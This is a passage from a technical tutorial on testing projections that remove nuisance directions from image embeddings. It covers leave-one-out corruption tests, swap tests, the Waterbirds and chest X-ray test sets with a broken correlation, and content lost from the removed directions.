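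Even 69.3% may be slightly too high, because $k = 10$ did best of the eleven values on the test images. Choosing $k$ on the validation images would have avoided this.

The same 11 corruptions appear in both sets, so these figures do not show what happens with an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, Kirti and Zylberberg found a separate set of directions for each corruption, removed each set from images with each of the 11 corruptions, and arranged the accuracies in an 11 × 11 table. They conclude that the directions are largely specific to one corruption. Removing the directions of blur therefore probably gives little protection from noise, and a pooled set may fail on a scanner fault it did not include. They found and tested these directions on the same images, which probably exaggerates how much better each set works on its own corruption.

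To estimate performance on a new alteration, one can leave each alteration out in turn. With 11 corruptions, one finds the directions from ten, tests them on the eleventh, and repeats this until each corruption has been left out once. *TRACE* (2026) used a similar test for software that copies the style of one picture onto another. It excluded a family of styles when estimating the style directions, used that family only for testing, and reports that the directions still worked. Related alterations should stay on the same side of the split, because testing on motion blur after fitting on defocus blur gives little evidence of how well the directions will work for a change of stain.

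A system may also meet a familiar alteration at an unfamiliar strength. Kirti and Zylberberg trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with either weak or strong colour changes, and tested them on the other strength. Networks trained on strong changes lost only about 1–2% on weak ones. Those trained on weak changes lost more on strong ones, though the noise penalty reduced the drop. It is therefore sensible to include the strongest changes the system will meet, as long as they preserve the meaning.

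The blood-cell result has other limits. Kirti and Zylberberg used a single architecture and two datasets, and they tested removing directions on only one of the datasets. Accuracy after removal had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three training runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain a gain of 8.4 points, but all three runs used the same images. They also write in an appendix that they corrupted only the test images, which conflicts with their account of finding directions on corrupted validation images.

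### Swapping the removed part

In a swap, one gives an input the removed part of another:

$$z' = Pz_1 + VV^\top z_2$$

If $V$ holds only nuisance, the classifier should give $z'$ the same label as $z_1$. Take the two birds from the first example of a projection, with embeddings (10, 20) and (26, 32) and the colour direction (0.8, 0.6). The kept part of the first is (−6, 8), and the removed part of the second is (32, 24). Their sum is (26, 32), which is the embedding of the second bird. The classifier will therefore name the second species, so the swap shows that the supposed colour direction also separates the two species.

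Deletion sets the embedding's component along $V$ to zero, a value that may not occur for any real input. A swap avoids this by using the component from another real input, although the resulting combination may still be unusual. To control for this, one can compare swaps between inputs of different classes with swaps between inputs of the same class. If only swaps between different classes change the output, the component along $V$ probably carries class information.

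An unchanged output shows that this classifier does not use the removed part, but another classifier might. A changed output may be hard to interpret when the output depends on style as well as content, as in the swaps between sentences in language models.

### Test sets with a broken correlation

All six tests examine only the directions in $V$, so they miss any spurious feature that the alterations didn't change, such as the pond behind a duck. The chosen directions may pass every test while the classifier still identifies ducks by their ponds. An ordinary test set will not reveal this either, because most of its ducks are also on ponds.

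A test set can expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature if the link between that feature and the answer no longer holds there. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. It has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, but in the test set the background is independent of the type of bird.

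Imagine two classifiers, one that looks only at the background and another that looks only at the bird and is right 85% of the time:

| Test set | Pictures in which the background fits the bird | Accuracy from background alone | Accuracy from bird alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| No link | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed link | 10% | 10% | 85% |

On the ordinary test set, the classifier that ignores the bird looks better. Puli and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 90% of training images, and the test set reversed this relationship. An ordinary network scored 68.0%, and a method given background labels scored 87.2%. They built a similar test for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and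 the test set reversed this. Ordinary training scored 65.3%, and the method given each image's collection scored 81.7%.

One can test a projection this way by training a classifier on the part of each embedding that the projection keeps, using the training data in which bird and background are linked, and measuring its accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. If the projection has removed the background, accuracy should rise for the rare combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If it has removed the bird but kept the background, the classifier has to rely on the background, so accuracy should fall for the rare combinations and stay high for the common ones. If accuracy changes little and remains low for the rare combinations, the classifier probably still relies on a feature that the alterations did not change.

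Darbinyan and colleagues estimated the accuracy possible with ResNet-50 embeddings by training linear classifiers on parts of the test set with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, and testing them on the rest. Accuracy in the worst group averaged 82.9%, compared with 60.2% for a classifier trained on the usual data, in which bird type and background are linked. The embeddings therefore contained enough information about the birds for higher accuracy, and most of the shortfall came from which information the classifier had learned to use.

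Such a test set breaks only the link its makers had in mind. For example, waterbirds might still tend to be smaller in the frame than landbirds because photographers cannot get close to them, and pasting the birds onto new backgrounds may not change that. Training a classifier on the shuffled pictures that Puli and colleagues used, then testing it on shuffled pictures from the new test set, can help find leftover links.

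### Content that the labels omit

A direction that carries content can also pass the tests if the labels do not record that content. BloodMNIST has a single label for immature granulocytes, a group of white blood cells at several stages of development. If one of the deleted directions separates these stages, deleting it would not change accuracy on the eight labels, the removed part would not help to predict them, and swapping that part between cells at different stages would not change the output. But a doctor who later wanted to know a cell's stage could no longer get it from the embedding.

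One can test for the loss by labelling other properties that people may want to know, even if only for a few hundred inputs, and training a classifier to predict them from the removed part. More images with the original labels would not reveal the loss. Another test is to edit inputs so that one of these other properties changes. Neither test can cover a use that nobody has thought of, so anyone who shares embeddings for several purposes should store the originals and apply the projection separately for each task.
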